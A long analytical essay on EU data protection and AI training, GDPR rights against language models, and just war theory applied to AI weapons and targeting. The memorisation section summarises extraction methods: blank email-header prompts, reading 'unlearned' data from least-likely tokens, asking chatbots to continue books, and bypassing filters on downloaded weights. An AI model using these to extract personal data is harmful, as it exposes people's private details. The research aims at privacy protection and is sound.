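The clause is now Article 88bis. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that it lets organisations process personal data without consent, on the basis of legitimate interests, when they develop or operate an AI system or model. The balancing test still applies. Safeguards and the right to object under Article 21 apply to all AI processing, whatever its legal ground. Sensitive data may be present only as an incidental residue. An organisation that finds any must delete it or, if that is technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

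The right to object is weaker than the Commission planned. Under Article 21, people have to give reasons relating to their particular situation, and the company can refuse if it shows compelling grounds. An unconditional right would have let the motorcyclist object without giving reasons.

noyb, a campaign group founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, criticised the Council's text two days after the vote. In *AI* (2026), noyb calls the text a "digital expropriation" that would let companies use almost any personal data, including decades-old chats and data about people who were never their customers. The group argues that the clause assumes a company's interest prevails, and that the safeguards add nothing because they would apply anyway. It expects the largest American companies to gain most, since few European firms have as much data or capital.

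noyb goes too far when it writes that processing would be "automatically" lawful, if Cornelißen is right that the balancing test survives. Its point about redundant safeguards is better, and it leads to a more serious defect. "Developing or operating AI" names a technique, and a technique is not a purpose. An employer who ranks applicants is operating an AI system just as much as a hospital that reads scans. The clause would help both of them with the legal ground while telling a regulator nothing about which use is acceptable. *Digital Omnibus*, a legal commentary with the subtitle "No Relief for Data Protection in AI", makes a similar complaint from the companies' side. They could already rely on legitimate interests, it argues, and the clause doesn't solve their actual problem, that they often cannot predict what a system will derive from the data.

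Supporters mainly want legal certainty. *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), from CERRE, a Brussels think tank on regulation, counts the clause among the package's gains because legal doubt has held back European AI development, but warns that other parts of the package could bring the doubt back. *Digital Regulation*, from the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives some support to the concern about legal doubt. It reports that regulators accept legitimate interests as a basis for AI in principle, but that relying on it is often difficult in practice. Irish ministers, who led the Council's talks, promised lower compliance costs and more competitiveness, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

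Legal certainty matters because a start-up needs to know before training whether its model will be lawful. But a clause that keeps case-by-case balancing leaves much of the doubt in place, and removing the balancing would end the protection along with the doubt. Some compliance professionals also oppose the change. Kitson (2026) reports in *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy* that 64 percent of 114 senior compliance professionals surveyed in Irish financial services opposed letting organisations use personal data for AI without first obtaining consent. The sample is small and comes from one industry, but the change would affect that industry.

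The vote was not a clear test of opinion on AI training. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. Estonia, Bulgaria and Latvia had objected to the AI clause. Germany objected to other matters, including the missing impact assessment and the rules on cookies, and had pushed for looser data protection overall.

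Parliament has yet to decide, and two lead negotiators disagree about the basic aim (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*). Marina Kaljurand, a Social Democrat, rejects compromises on data protection and doubts that weakening it can make Europe more competitive. Aura Salla, of the centre-right European People's Party, wants real deregulation and believes that Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it permits the use of data. She would also like American companies to pay for European data, which is closer to Leo XIV's idea of data as a product of many contributors than to anything in the GDPR.

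Parliament has more than 1,500 amendments to work through and should settle its position in February 2027. It has to do that before it can negotiate a final text with the Council. Until that text takes effect, developers have to pass the three-step test as it stands. The negotiators could still require a company to name its intended use before relying on the clause, with hiring and insurance treated as separate purposes.

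## Personal data, accuracy and erasure

The man who wrote about his warehouse job on a motorcycling forum in 2009 has rights over his post regardless of why anyone collected it. Under the GDPR, he can ask an organisation for a copy of the data it holds about him (Article 15), require it to correct mistakes (Article 16) and, in certain circumstances, require it to delete the data (Article 17). Article 5 also requires the organisation to keep personal data accurate. The forum's owner can do all this in a few minutes by searching the database for his username, and deleting his post leaves every other post unchanged.

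The rights to rectification and erasure assume a record that somebody can find, change and delete without affecting other records. But the GDPR's definition of personal data covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, in whatever form. A language model can therefore fall under the definition without containing any such record.

### How a model keeps what it learned

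Training a language model takes four steps:

1. A program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a number.
2. The model takes in a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next.
3. The training program checks which token did come next and changes the model's weights very slightly, so that this token would have been more probable.
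4. The program repeats this across the whole training text, which for a large model runs to trillions of tokens.

Training on the sentence about the warehouse job changes a great many weights slightly, and later sentences change the same weights again. The finished file has no entry for the sentence's author. The Hamburg DPA's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper from the city's data protection authority, illustrates this with the name Mia Müller. The model splits the name into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", which also appear in other words, and its weights make "ller" likely to follow "Mü" in some contexts. Researchers can trace some facts to particular parts of a network, but nobody can search the weights for everything about Mia Müller, so in practice people run the model to find out what it has kept about her.

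### Whether the weights are personal data

Based on this account of storage, the Hamburg authority concluded in July 2024 that language models contain no personal data. It reasoned that an IP address or a vehicle identification number is a string of characters that serves to identify a particular device or car, and so a person, while a fragment like "ller" identifies nobody. It added that a model generates its output anew rather than retrieving it. Under EU case law, information is personal only if someone could identify the person by lawful means and without disproportionate effort. The authority doubted that attacks designed to extract training text meet that standard, because they take expertise and money and may be illegal in Germany.

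If Hamburg's data protection authority is right, a company that merely stores a model is not processing personal data, and people's data rights apply only to a chatbot's inputs and outputs.

The EDPB took a different view in December 2024. It agreed that models usually contain no records that anyone could isolate, but held that personal data may remain "absorbed" in the weights, because information can relate to a person even when encoded. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of getting personal data out of it is insignificant for every person in the training data. The test covers both direct extraction from the weights and ordinary questions, and takes account of all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Germany's federal regulator, BfDI (2025), also disagreed with Hamburg, noting that models can reproduce personal information verbatim.

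Hamburg's argument from tokens would also imply that an ordinary text file contains no personal data. A single letter in such a file gives no information about Mia Müller, but the file is still personal data because the letters together do. Whether a model contains personal data depends on whether it can reconstruct that information, which researchers can measure.

### What comes back out

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 downloadable models on 200 books. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They repeated this every ten characters to the end of the book. A model that gives each correct token a 90 percent probability has a 0.5 percent chance of producing all 50 (0.9 to the 50th power). A 50 percent chance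 requires a probability of about 98.6 percent for each token.

Passages that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had at least a 50 percent chance of reproducing word for word covered 43 percent of the first Harry Potter book. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the writers suing Meta, the figure was 0.12 percent. Coincidence does not explain the Harry Potter result, because the same test on books published after the model's training detected only copyright notices and popular quotations. It is hard to argue that a model is creating long passages afresh when it reproduces them word for word. But the model had memorised only about 0.6 percent of passages across the wider collection, and the web contains far more copies of Harry Potter than of a post on a motorcycling forum.

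In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) studied a situation closer to the motorcyclist's. They trained models from scratch after inserting biographies, many of them invented, into the training text between 1 and 256 times. In a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, 16 copies were enough for someone who already knew most of a biography to infer the missing detail with nearly 100 percent accuracy. Someone who knew only the name did much worse. The models also memorised less when the researchers put the same biographies into five times as much text. Commercial developers use trillions of tokens, so a post that appears once probably leaves little that anyone could recover, although larger models also memorise more.

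Other work supports Hamburg's warning that a plausible personal detail in an output need not come from memory. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models the text that came just before an email address or phone number in their training data, in 32 languages. The largest model completed about 1 percent of the email addresses and 0.2 percent of the phone numbers. Most of these successes came from prompts that contained clues to the answer, such as a name from which anyone could guess the address. Without such clues, the rate fell almost to zero.

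However, *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes an attack that needed no clues or expertise. The researchers prompted GPT-J, an open model from 2021, 5,000 times with a blank email header, and on average the replies contained 374 different addresses from the company emails in its training data. Anyone can check an email address by writing to it. Hamburg's argument that an attacker needs the training data to tell real details from invented ones therefore fails for email addresses, though it holds for many other facts.

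Hamburg is probably right about most people, but the EDPB has the better rule. One model had memorised one book almost completely even though its average was 0.6 percent. Similarly, even when the average risk is low, anyone may be able to obtain a few people's details. The same file can hold personal data about a senator and none about the motorcyclist, who has no easy way to find out whether it holds his.

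### Retraining and unlearning

If the motorcyclist asks for erasure, the developer can delete his post from its stored training text. To be certain of removing the post's influence on the finished model, the developer has to retrain the model without it. Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 70B took about 7 million hours of chip time, which would cost $14 million at an assumed $2 an hour. The GDPR normally gives an organisation one month to respond to a request. Retraining every month would cost $168 million a year, even for this model, which is small by the standards of 2026.

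The cost of retraining doesn't rise with each request, though, because a single run can leave out everyone who has asked. Developers train new models anyway and could drop those people's text then for little extra money. Erasure would be delayed, since the old model would keep what it had learned until the company withdrew it. Regulators can also order a company to destroy a model, as the US Federal Trade Commission did in 2021 with a photo app that had misused its customers' pictures. That suits a developer who broke the law in building the model, but it is out of proportion to one person's request.

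Developers would prefer to change the model they already have. Approximate unlearning usually means a short period of extra training that makes the unwanted text less probable while trying to preserve the model's other abilities. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tested whether this removes the information. They invented 400 people, gave each a birth year, blood type, postcode and social insurance number, and trained a model until it recited every answer. They then used five unlearning methods to try to remove the details of a few of these people.

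One method made the model answer questions about the postcodes with nonsense. The researchers still recovered about 97 percent of what it had supposedly forgotten by looking at the probabilities inside the model and picking the *least* likely letter or digit for each position in the postcode. The method had pushed the right characters to the bottom of the ranking, where anyone who knew this could find them. Another method trained the model to reply that it didn't know. It seemed to remove 82 percent of the information about birth years, but only 3 percent was still missing once the researchers restricted the model's answers to plausible years. They recovered nothing from a comparison model that had never seen the data.

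The 97 percent figure comes from the postcodes of five people, and one of the five methods held up considerably better. The attack also requires access to the model's internal probabilities, which users of a commercial chatbot rarely have in full. But according to *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), a model can pass the standard tests and still reveal the information when a user rephrases the question or asks it to play a role. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey, lists guarantees of forgetting among the field's unsolved problems.

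A regulator with unlimited staff could therefore order a developer to leave the motorcyclist out of the training text for its next model, and could check that it had. It could also order unlearning in the current model, but could not reliably tell whether the developer had complied.

### Arve Hjalmar Holmen

Holmen, a Norwegian from Trondheim, asked ChatGPT who he was. Fortune (2025) reported that the answer described him as a man convicted of murdering two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, and of trying to murder a third, and sentenced to 21 years in prison. None of it had happened. On 20 March 2025 noyb (2025) complained on his behalf to the Norwegian data protection authority that OpenAI had breached the GDPR's accuracy principle, which also applies in Norway. According to the newspaper Dawn, noyb asked the authority to fine OpenAI and order it to delete the defamatory output and adjust the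 model.

By then ChatGPT had begun to search the web and no longer called Holmen a murderer, but noyb maintained that the false information was still in the system. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published decision on the complaint. In April 2024, noyb had filed an earlier complaint in Austria about false information concerning its founder, Max Schrems. Ruschemeier notes that OpenAI did not correct the error or answer Schrems's request to know what data it had processed.

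The Hamburg authority's position does not help OpenAI here, because the authority accepts that people can demand correction of a chatbot's output. It also does not matter that the story was invented. *Data Protection and Large Language Models*, a training text for data protection professionals, explains that a false statement about an identifiable person is still personal data, because accuracy is a duty that applies to personal data, not part of its definition.

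OpenAI's best defence is that ChatGPT predicts text and warns users that it can make mistakes. A 2017 ruling by the EU's highest court gives this some support. It held that a candidate's wrong answers in an exam are not inaccurate data, because their purpose is to show what the candidate knew. By analogy, ChatGPT's answer accurately shows what the model predicts. But people who ask ChatGPT who a man is want to learn about him, not about the model, and a small notice at the bottom of the screen doesn't change what a neighbour or an employer would think after reading the answer.

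A correction is harder to define for a chatbot than for a file. When a clerk corrects a file, everyone who reads it afterwards sees the new entry. A chatbot generates a new answer for each user, so deleting the text on Holmen's screen doesn't change what the next person reads. Suppose OpenAI adjusts the model until only one answer in 1,000 still falsely says that he killed his children. If 5,000 people ask about him, about five will read the accusation. The right to rectification sets no acceptable error rate, because a corrected file doesn't need one. A regulator applying it to a chatbot would have to choose a rate and decide how many wordings of the question the company must test.

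Web search avoids part of this problem because it gives answers a record to draw on. If ChatGPT bases its answer on a newspaper article, Holmen can see which article it used and ask the newspaper to correct it. The background condition then holds again, at least for answers that follow their sources, but not when the model answers from its weights alone.

### The attempt to narrow the definition

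The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, which would also make it easier to establish a legal basis for AI training, originally included a change to the definition of personal data. As White describes it, data would have counted as personal for an organisation only if that organisation itself could realistically use it to identify someone. If a hospital gave a research firm coded patient records and kept the key, the records could be personal data for the hospital but not for the firm.

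The change would also have let a company that downloads an AI model, and has no realistic means of extracting personal data from it, treat the weights as free of personal data, even if a specialist laboratory could extract a lot. Many companies that use AI would then have reached Hamburg's conclusion without anyone deciding whether it was right.

In February 2026 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor urged lawmakers to reject the change. They argued that it went beyond the case law of the EU's highest court and would significantly narrow the concept of personal data. They also objected to letting the Commission decide when pseudonymised data stops being personal, because that determines the scope of the whole law. The Council sided with them in October 2026, keeping the existing definition and adding provisions on pseudonymisation. Parliament has not yet taken a position.

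If the change had been adopted, a political choice would have freed companies using AI from the rights described here, regardless of the technical difficulties. For now, the EDPB's test still applies, and regulators have to decide how small a risk must be to count as "insignificant".

### Blocking and filtering

Most requests will therefore lead to a filter, which the Hamburg authority recommends. A filter is separate software that checks the question or the answer and blocks it if it matches a rule, such as a ban on a particular name.

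In 2014 the EU's highest court accepted a similar remedy when it ruled that Google had to remove links to old newspaper notices about a Spanish man's debts from the results of searches for his name. The newspaper could leave the notices online. The ruling helped him because most people who might have judged him by his debts would have found them through Google. By the same reasoning, a filter on a popular chatbot prevents much of the harm even if the model's weights don't change.

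A filter works best for someone with a rare name, like Holmen. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". OpenAI said a tool had flagged the name by mistake. The block affected everyone called David Mayer, not just whoever the flag referred to. Blocking also removes a false answer without correcting it, which comes close to erasure but is not rectification. If a chatbot wrongly says that a doctor has been struck off, she wants patients to learn that she still has her licence, and silence about her may look suspicious. A filter also requires the company to keep a list of the people who asked it to forget them.

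Filters on commercial chatbots are unreliable. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) got two chatbots to reproduce 70 and 77 percent of the first Harry Potter book simply by asking them to continue the text. Filters also run on the company's own servers, so anyone who downloads weights the company has published can ask the model about Holmen without a filter.

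## Last resort and legitimate authority in war

Just war theorists call the conditions for going to war *jus ad bellum* and keep them separate from the rules on conduct within a war. These conditions have to work in advance because nobody can undo an unnecessary war, whereas Holmen could complain after a chatbot gave a false answer, and a correction would still have done him some good. The conditions apply to the decision to fight, so they assume that someone makes that decision and has enough time to make it.

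| Condition | What it requires | What it assumes about the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Just cause | A grave wrong, above all an armed attack | Someone can establish the facts before acting |
| Legitimate authority | A decision by a body entitled to act for the political community | Identifiable people decide, and others can stop them |
| Right intention | The aim of a just peace, not conquest or revenge | Whoever decides has motives that others can question |
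| Last resort | No peaceful alternative with a good chance of working | The threat grows slowly enough for talks |
| Proportionality | Expected good that outweighs the expected harm to everyone | Someone can roughly foresee the course of the war |

Lists of the criteria for a just decision to go to war vary. *Autonomous weapon systems and jus ad bellum* (Blanchard and Taddeo, 2022) leaves out right intention, while the Catholic Church's Catechism adds a serious chance of success. Last resort does not oblige a government to try every conceivable alternative, since someone could always think of another. Proportionality treats benefits and harms differently. In an example from the philosopher Thomas Hurka, which *The Automation of Authority* (Phillips, 2021) uses to explain this, a government must count any economic damage against a war but may not count an economic boom in its favour.

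Medieval rulers needed weeks to assemble an army, which gave them time to reconsider. That time had shrunk long before AI. In September 1983 Soviet satellites indicated that five American missiles were in flight, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had minutes to judge the alarm. He correctly reported it as false, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles.

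### Cheaper wars

The argument that AI weapons undermine last resort starts from leaders' fear of losing soldiers. Blanchard and Taddeo trace it to writers such as the computer scientist Noel Sharkey, who argued in 2008 that the prospect of soldiers coming home in body bags strongly inhibits military action. The philosopher Peter Asaro added that leaders of democracies have to win over a reluctant public, which wants to know how many of its own soldiers will die. Weapons that fight without soldiers remove much of this deterrent for the side that has them, so its leaders have less reason to keep negotiating.

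Suppose a government values winning a dispute at 100. Further talks have a 40 percent chance of success and a burden the government rates at 10, so they are worth 30 on average. War has an 80 percent chance of success, but the government rates its own side's losses at 60, so war is worth only 20 and the government keeps talking. If autonomous weapons cut those losses to 30, war is worth 50 and the government attacks, even though talks are as likely to succeed as before.

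Leo XIV endorses the argument in paragraph 197 of *Magnifica Humanitas*. He writes that autonomous weapons make war more "feasible" and less subject to human control, and that this violates the principle of last resort.

Some history supports the worry. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days over Kosovo, largely from high altitude, and lost nobody in combat. Blanchard and Taddeo acknowledge that critics accused NATO of shifting the risk onto civilians and of failing the test of last resort. A 1973 US law generally requires the president to end "hostilities" after 60 days unless Congress approves them. During the 2011 air campaign in Libya, the Obama administration argued that the law did not apply, partly because American forces faced little risk of casualties. The safety of those forces thus weakened a legal check on war, even though the weapons were ordinary aircraft, missiles and remotely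 piloted drones.

But cheap weapons help defenders too, and an attacker who expects heavy losses has more reason to negotiate. The argument is strongest where only one side has the weapons. Phillips also discusses the political theorist Heather Roff, who expects other states to arm themselves in response and resentment to make peace harder to reach. He replies that the states able to build such weapons are large, stable democracies with abundant oversight. That was already doubtful in 2021, because Russia and China were also developing them. Libya also shows how a democracy can argue its way around oversight.

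Blanchard and Taddeo, whose research the British Ministry of Defence sponsored, think the principles for going to war are the wrong tool for judging autonomous weapons. Last resort binds political leaders. If they attack while a promising alternative remains, the war is unjust whatever weapons they use. Whether leaders obey the principle is an empirical question, and if they don't, that is neither a flaw in the principle nor a property of the weapon. Blanchard and Taddeo also reject a related argument from proportionality. Nobody can calculate how the cost of one war affects the number of later wars, or judge from a weapon's precision whether a whole war is worth its harm. They add that new weapons change what counts as war, so comparing how often wars occur before and after a weapon's introduction may be misleading. They do not conclude that autonomous weapons are acceptable.

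They are right about the principle, and Leo XIV's wording is too strong, because an easier war violates last resort only when somebody starts it too early. Suppose the war in the example would also do 200 in harm to the people on the other side. The total harm falls from 260 to 230, still far above the expected gain of 80. The principle therefore gives the same guidance as before, and a government that counted everyone's losses would refuse to fight in both cases.

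The principle of last resort protects people less well when AI weapons replace soldiers. Leaders' fear of losing their own troops gave them a selfish reason to follow it, much as employers' need for workers gave them a reason to pay fairly. Without that reason, a government has to rely on conscience or law. Institutions therefore need to provide the restraint. For example, a parliament could require its approval for any sustained attack, based on how much force the military uses rather than the danger to its troops.

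### AI advice on using force

Blanchard and Taddeo concede that technology can also distort judgements about whether war is a last resort. In the 1990s, Western planners came to believe that better information would make wars quick and nearly bloodless. The insurgency in Iraq discredited that belief. AI can now shape such judgements directly. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, the introduction to a collection of research on the subject, expect this to happen in two ways. Governments may automate self-defence, so that a system starts the fighting, for instance after a cyberattack. Or leaders may keep the decision but base it on a system's predictions and recommendations.

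Phillips tests automated self-defence with a case favourable to it. A state deploys a system in peacetime to watch armed groups abroad. The system detects a real and imminent attack that diplomacy cannot stop, and it strikes before anyone in government can respond, harming no more people than necessary. Phillips then asks, "Who went to war here?"

One answer is that the state did, since it authorised the system in advance and international law attributes the acts of a state's organs to the state. Phillips objects that authority also includes the power to refuse. Drawing on the philosopher Yitzhak Benbaji, he argues that the people in whose name a war is fought, and those it is meant to help, should be able to veto it, which they cannot do if a strike is over before they hear of it. Others would drop the requirement of authority if machines enforced the law more impartially than governments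 do, and Phillips grants that a competent system would hardly have started the Iraq War.

Delegation may settle who is responsible for a strike, but it doesn't give anyone a chance to prevent it. How much that matters depends on what the government delegates. A parliament can sensibly approve a system that shoots down incoming missiles, because it knows what it is approving. If it approves a system that may attack any group in any country, it consents to wars it cannot foresee, and the requirement of legitimate authority is met only formally.

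When AI only gives advice, a president still signs the order, so the requirement of legitimate authority appears to be met. *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom* (Renic, 2026) examines AI advice on whether a war has a reasonable prospect of success and whether a limited strike is likely to escalate. Both questions seem suited to software, which has no desire for revenge and can search far more data than any staff. People have a poor record of predicting success in war. In February 2022, for example, Russian and Western experts widely expected Russia to overwhelm Ukraine quickly.

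Renic still thinks optimism about such advice is largely misplaced. Some of his reasons, such as biased data and fabricated answers, may weaken as systems improve. His best reason, that success has no common measure, would hold even if forecasts were perfect. For Ukraine, success could mean recovering Crimea, recovering the land lost since 2022, or surviving as an independent state. In Libya, a good system would have predicted NATO's military victory, but it might have given leaders no information about the collapse of the state that followed or the slave markets that later appeared there.

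The choice of what to forecast bears on legitimate authority, which Renic does not discuss. Suppose a system gives a 90 percent chance that a hostile regime will fall, and would give a 20 percent chance of a stable government five years later if anyone asked. A president who sees only the first figure has an accurate forecast, but someone else chose the question. If an analyst or a contractor chose it, a person with no authority to start a war has made part of the decision. Leaders could guard against this by defining success in writing before they see any forecast, and by also asking for forecasts of the peaceful alternatives.

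Pressure to act is harder to remove. Renic warns of "action bias", a preference for doing something over doing nothing, like that of goalkeepers who dive for a penalty when they might do better to stand still. Erskine and Miller add that people tend to defer to computers, and that leaders may welcome a chance to hand over responsibility. Renic recommends deliberately keeping slack in the process, so that people have time to weigh moral and political questions, and identifying the points at which they can no longer intervene. Slack does little harm when a government is considering a war of choice but could do a great deal when missiles are on their way, which is one reason governments will want to automate defence first.

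### "Now outdated"

In paragraphs 189 to 192 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, his encyclical about AI, Leo XIV condemns the "normalization of war". He sees governments treating war as an instrument of politics again while first-hand memories of the world wars disappear. He calls just war theory "now outdated", though "without prejudice to the right to self-defense in the strictest sense". Because the encyclical is about AI, many readers took AI to be the reason. A headline from the Catholic news agency OSV News, *AI and ‘culture of power’ render just war theory outdated* (2026), names AI first. A report on the American bishops' website, USCCB's *What Pope Leo thinks about 'just war' theory* (2026), also says the theory no longer suffices in an age of advanced weapons and AI.

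In paragraph 192, Leo XIV bases the claim on the misuse of just war theory, which "has all too often been used to justify any kind ...". He presents the claim as a reaffirmation. His predecessor Francis wrote in 2020 that it had become very difficult to invoke the old criteria. The Religion News Service article *Pope Leo begins to update 'just war' theory* cites a precedent in Pius XII, who during the Second World War called the theory of war as a means of solving international conflicts "out of date".

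In June Leo XIV also told reporters that the theory is outdated because it dates from centuries when people could not imagine modern weapons or "human beings' ability for destruction" (Giangrave (2026), *Pope Leo says war with Iran is not a 'just war'*). That reason fits bombers and nuclear weapons better than AI, and it has different implications from paragraph 197. If weapons are too destructive, hardly any war can be proportionate, whereas if AI makes war too easy, governments will start wars they should have avoided, and the criteria show that they were wrong to do so. AI strengthens Leo XIV's case for stricter limits on war, but misuse is the main ground for calling the theory outdated.

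The war on Iran, which the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026, shows what he had in mind. In *Did Pope Leo actually reject just war theory?*, an essay in the Jesuit magazine America, the moral theologian Winright (2026) counts more than 100 articles and interviews that used the criteria to attack or defend the war. In April Vice President JD Vance answered the pope's criticism of war by citing the "more than 1,000-year tradition of just war theory". Winright complains that Vance named the theory without attending to its principles. Leo XIV replied in June that there was no just war in Iran. In the New York Times's version, he said that "the criteria for a just war" were not present, so he was applying the theory weeks after calling it outdated.

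*‘Magnifica Humanitas’ and the Just War Theory* (2026), published by the American Catholic media organisation Word on Fire, objects that Leo XIV offers no replacement for just war theory, cites only Francis in support, and relies throughout on last resort and the protection of civilians. Providence, a journal on Christianity and foreign policy, accuses both popes of "functional pacifism" and argues that the just war criteria apply in any age, including one of unprecedented technology.

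More sympathetic readers notice the same reliance but conclude that he never rejected the criteria. *Is the Ethic Behind Just War Outdated?*, a Catholic Moral Theology blog post also by Winright, quotes the philosopher Edward Feser, who thinks that what is outdated is applying the principles to permit war for purposes other than strict defence. RNS similarly reads the encyclical as making war harder to justify. This interpretation makes better sense of the exception for self-defence, because a government that claims to be defending itself still has to show that force is necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and it would need something like the old criteria to do so.

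Winright also recalls the Jesuit theologian John Courtney Murray, who remarked that the Ten Commandments do not lose their force because people break them. That only partly answers the charge of misuse, because even a sound rule restrains very little if any government can cite it in its own favour and nobody is in a position to contradict it. Whether war was a last resort often depends on whether talks still had a good chance of succeeding, and outsiders may not see the evidence for years. The problem is that there is no independent judge, and a new theory would need one as much as the old one does.

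Leo XIV's biggest change is to just cause. Older theorists also allowed wars to punish wrongs or recover property. The United Nations Charter of 1945 had already narrowed the lawful grounds to self-defence and force authorised by the Security Council, so his exception brings Church teaching closer to existing law. It leaves unclear whether war to rescue other peoples is allowed. John Paul II held in 2000 that disarming an aggressor could be obligatory when a population faced attack and peaceful efforts had failed. At the encyclical's launch, Cardinal Michael Czerny accepted a right to self-defence but called it "impossible to justify a war", according to *In AI encyclical, Pope Leo moves church’s needle on slavery, just war*.

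The Catholic Church has not settled the matter. In June, 178 cardinals met to discuss the encyclical, and Peterson's *Cardinals describe candid discussions on war, synodality at Pope Leo's consistory* reports a reminder that just-war theory "was meant to be a constraint on war". By November the Vatican was reviewing the doctrine, according to Mathis's *Is the Catholic Church's just-war theory obsolete?* (2026), which quotes The Atlantic on the search for a "successor theory".

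Any successor that keeps the exception for self-defence will have to address how AI affects it. Leo XIV warns that AI can turn defence into "threat prediction", which would let a government claim to be defending itself against an attack that nobody has launched. Suppose a system checks each week whether a rival is about to attack. It catches 95 percent of real preparations and raises a false alarm in 2 percent of quiet weeks. If the rival really prepares an attack in one week out of 1,000, only about one alarm in 22 is genuine. The government would receive roughly one false alarm a year, and could truthfully describe the system as 95 percent reliable at detecting attacks. A rule of strict self-defence would have to require evidence beyond the alarm, and someone with the time and authority to examine it.

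## Discrimination and proportionality in war

Most warnings from a system that looks for rare attacks are false, and the same arithmetic applies when software searches for combatants among civilians during a war. Two rules govern conduct in war: discrimination, which determines whom soldiers may attack, and proportionality, which limits the harm that an attack on a legitimate target may do to civilians.

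### What the two rules require

In just war theory, discrimination forbids soldiers to aim at people who take no part in the fighting. Michael Walzer argues that everyone has a right not to be attacked and loses it only by doing something such as taking up arms. Civilians can still die when soldiers attack a tank in a village. Theorists judge such deaths by the doctrine of double effect, which they trace to Aquinas. It allows an attacker to cause harm that he foresees but does not intend, if the good he expects is great enough. Walzer thought this too lenient and argued that soldiers must also accept some risk to themselves to reduce the harm.

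Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions turned both rules into treaty law in 1977. Article 48 requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The United States and Israel have never ratified the protocol, but both accept the two rules as customary law.

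A soldier in uniform is a lawful target even when asleep. A civilian who takes a direct part in the fighting loses protection only while doing so, and a soldier who surrenders becomes protected. Under Article 50 of the protocol, an attacker who doubts whether someone is a civilian must treat that person as one, and Article 52 sets a similar presumption for buildings such as schools. Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, and to cancel the attack if they discover a mistake.

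An attack must satisfy both discrimination and proportionality. No military gain can justify aiming at a civilian, and an attack on a correctly identified officer is still unlawful if it would do excessive harm to families living in the same building.

### What an accuracy figure leaves out

Suppose a territory has 1,000,000 inhabitants, of whom 20,000 (2 percent) are combatants. A system flags 90 percent of the combatants and wrongly flags 5 percent of the civilians. It therefore flags 18,000 combatants and 49,000 civilians, so only about 27 percent of the people it flags are combatants. Its maker could still truthfully advertise an accuracy of about 95 percent, because the system classifies 949,000 people correctly, although a system that flagged nobody would be 98 percent accurate.

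Rules of engagement, the orders on when and where troops may use force, can change the result without any change to the software, and so can the people who check the list.

| How the army uses the system | Combatants marked | Civilians marked | Share who are combatants |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the whole population, with no check | 18,000 | 49,000 | 27% |
| A checker removes only the women | 18,000 | 24,500 | 42% |
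| A checker removes 80% of the civilians and, by mistake, 10% of the combatants | 16,200 | 9,800 | 62% |
| Only in a front-line area with 20,000 people, half of them combatants | 9,000 | 500 | 95% |

The second row assumes that all combatants are men and that half of the wrongly marked civilians are women. The last row needs no checker because restricting the system to the front line removes most of the civilians it could mistake for combatants. An accuracy figure is therefore of little use for judging discrimination unless the reader also knows where and on whom the army will use the system.

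A hundred analysts working ten hours a day need 67 days to check the 67,000 names if they spend an hour on each, but less than four hours if they spend 20 seconds. Even with enough time, the check in the third row works only if the analysts have evidence that the software did not use, because analysts who look at the same phone records will tend to repeat its mistakes.

### Why proportionality has no error rate

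A developer can measure how well a system recognises combatants because, at least in principle, each person either is or is not a combatant. Proportionality judgements have no such correct answers to measure a system against. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, divides the proportionality test into three assessments: the military advantage of an attack, the harm to civilians, and whether that harm is excessive in relation to the advantage.

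Software can help most with estimating civilian harm, since armed forces already have formal methods for doing so. Military advantage depends on context. Destroying a bridge may bring a great advantage just before enemy reserves need to cross it and almost none afterward.

Comparing civilian harm with military advantage is harder still, because they have no agreed common unit. The legal scholar Elliot Winter has proposed counting both in lives, those the attack would take and those it would save. Heller answers that this isn't always possible and quotes the example of an attack that would destroy vital civilian infrastructure along with one tank and its crew of four. Any rule for weighing the infrastructure against the tank and crew would be a moral choice that somebody made in advance. Training a system on commanders' past decisions wouldn't solve this, because it would learn what commanders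 had accepted, including attacks they should have refused.

Heller replies that human soldiers are no better at this. Civilians can move into the target area during the 15 minutes a cruise missile may take to arrive. He also points to cases that would be easy for a machine, such as shooting down missiles or attacking a submarine far from any civilian. These points are fair, but the vagueness of the rule matters less when somebody has considered the particular attack. Courts ask what a reasonable commander would have decided with the information available, which assumes that a commander weighed the case.

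Mistakes about who is a combatant also distort judgments of proportionality. Suppose an army plans to bomb a house where a targeted man lives with four relatives. If he is certainly a combatant, the attack kills four civilians for one combatant. If the only evidence against him is the unchecked list, on which 27 percent are combatants, he is probably a civilian too, and such attacks would kill an average of 17 to 18 civilians for each combatant. The rule on doubt should stop the attack before anyone makes this calculation, but an officer who treats the list as certain will miss both the doubt and the higher civilian toll.

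### Frightened soldiers and calm machines

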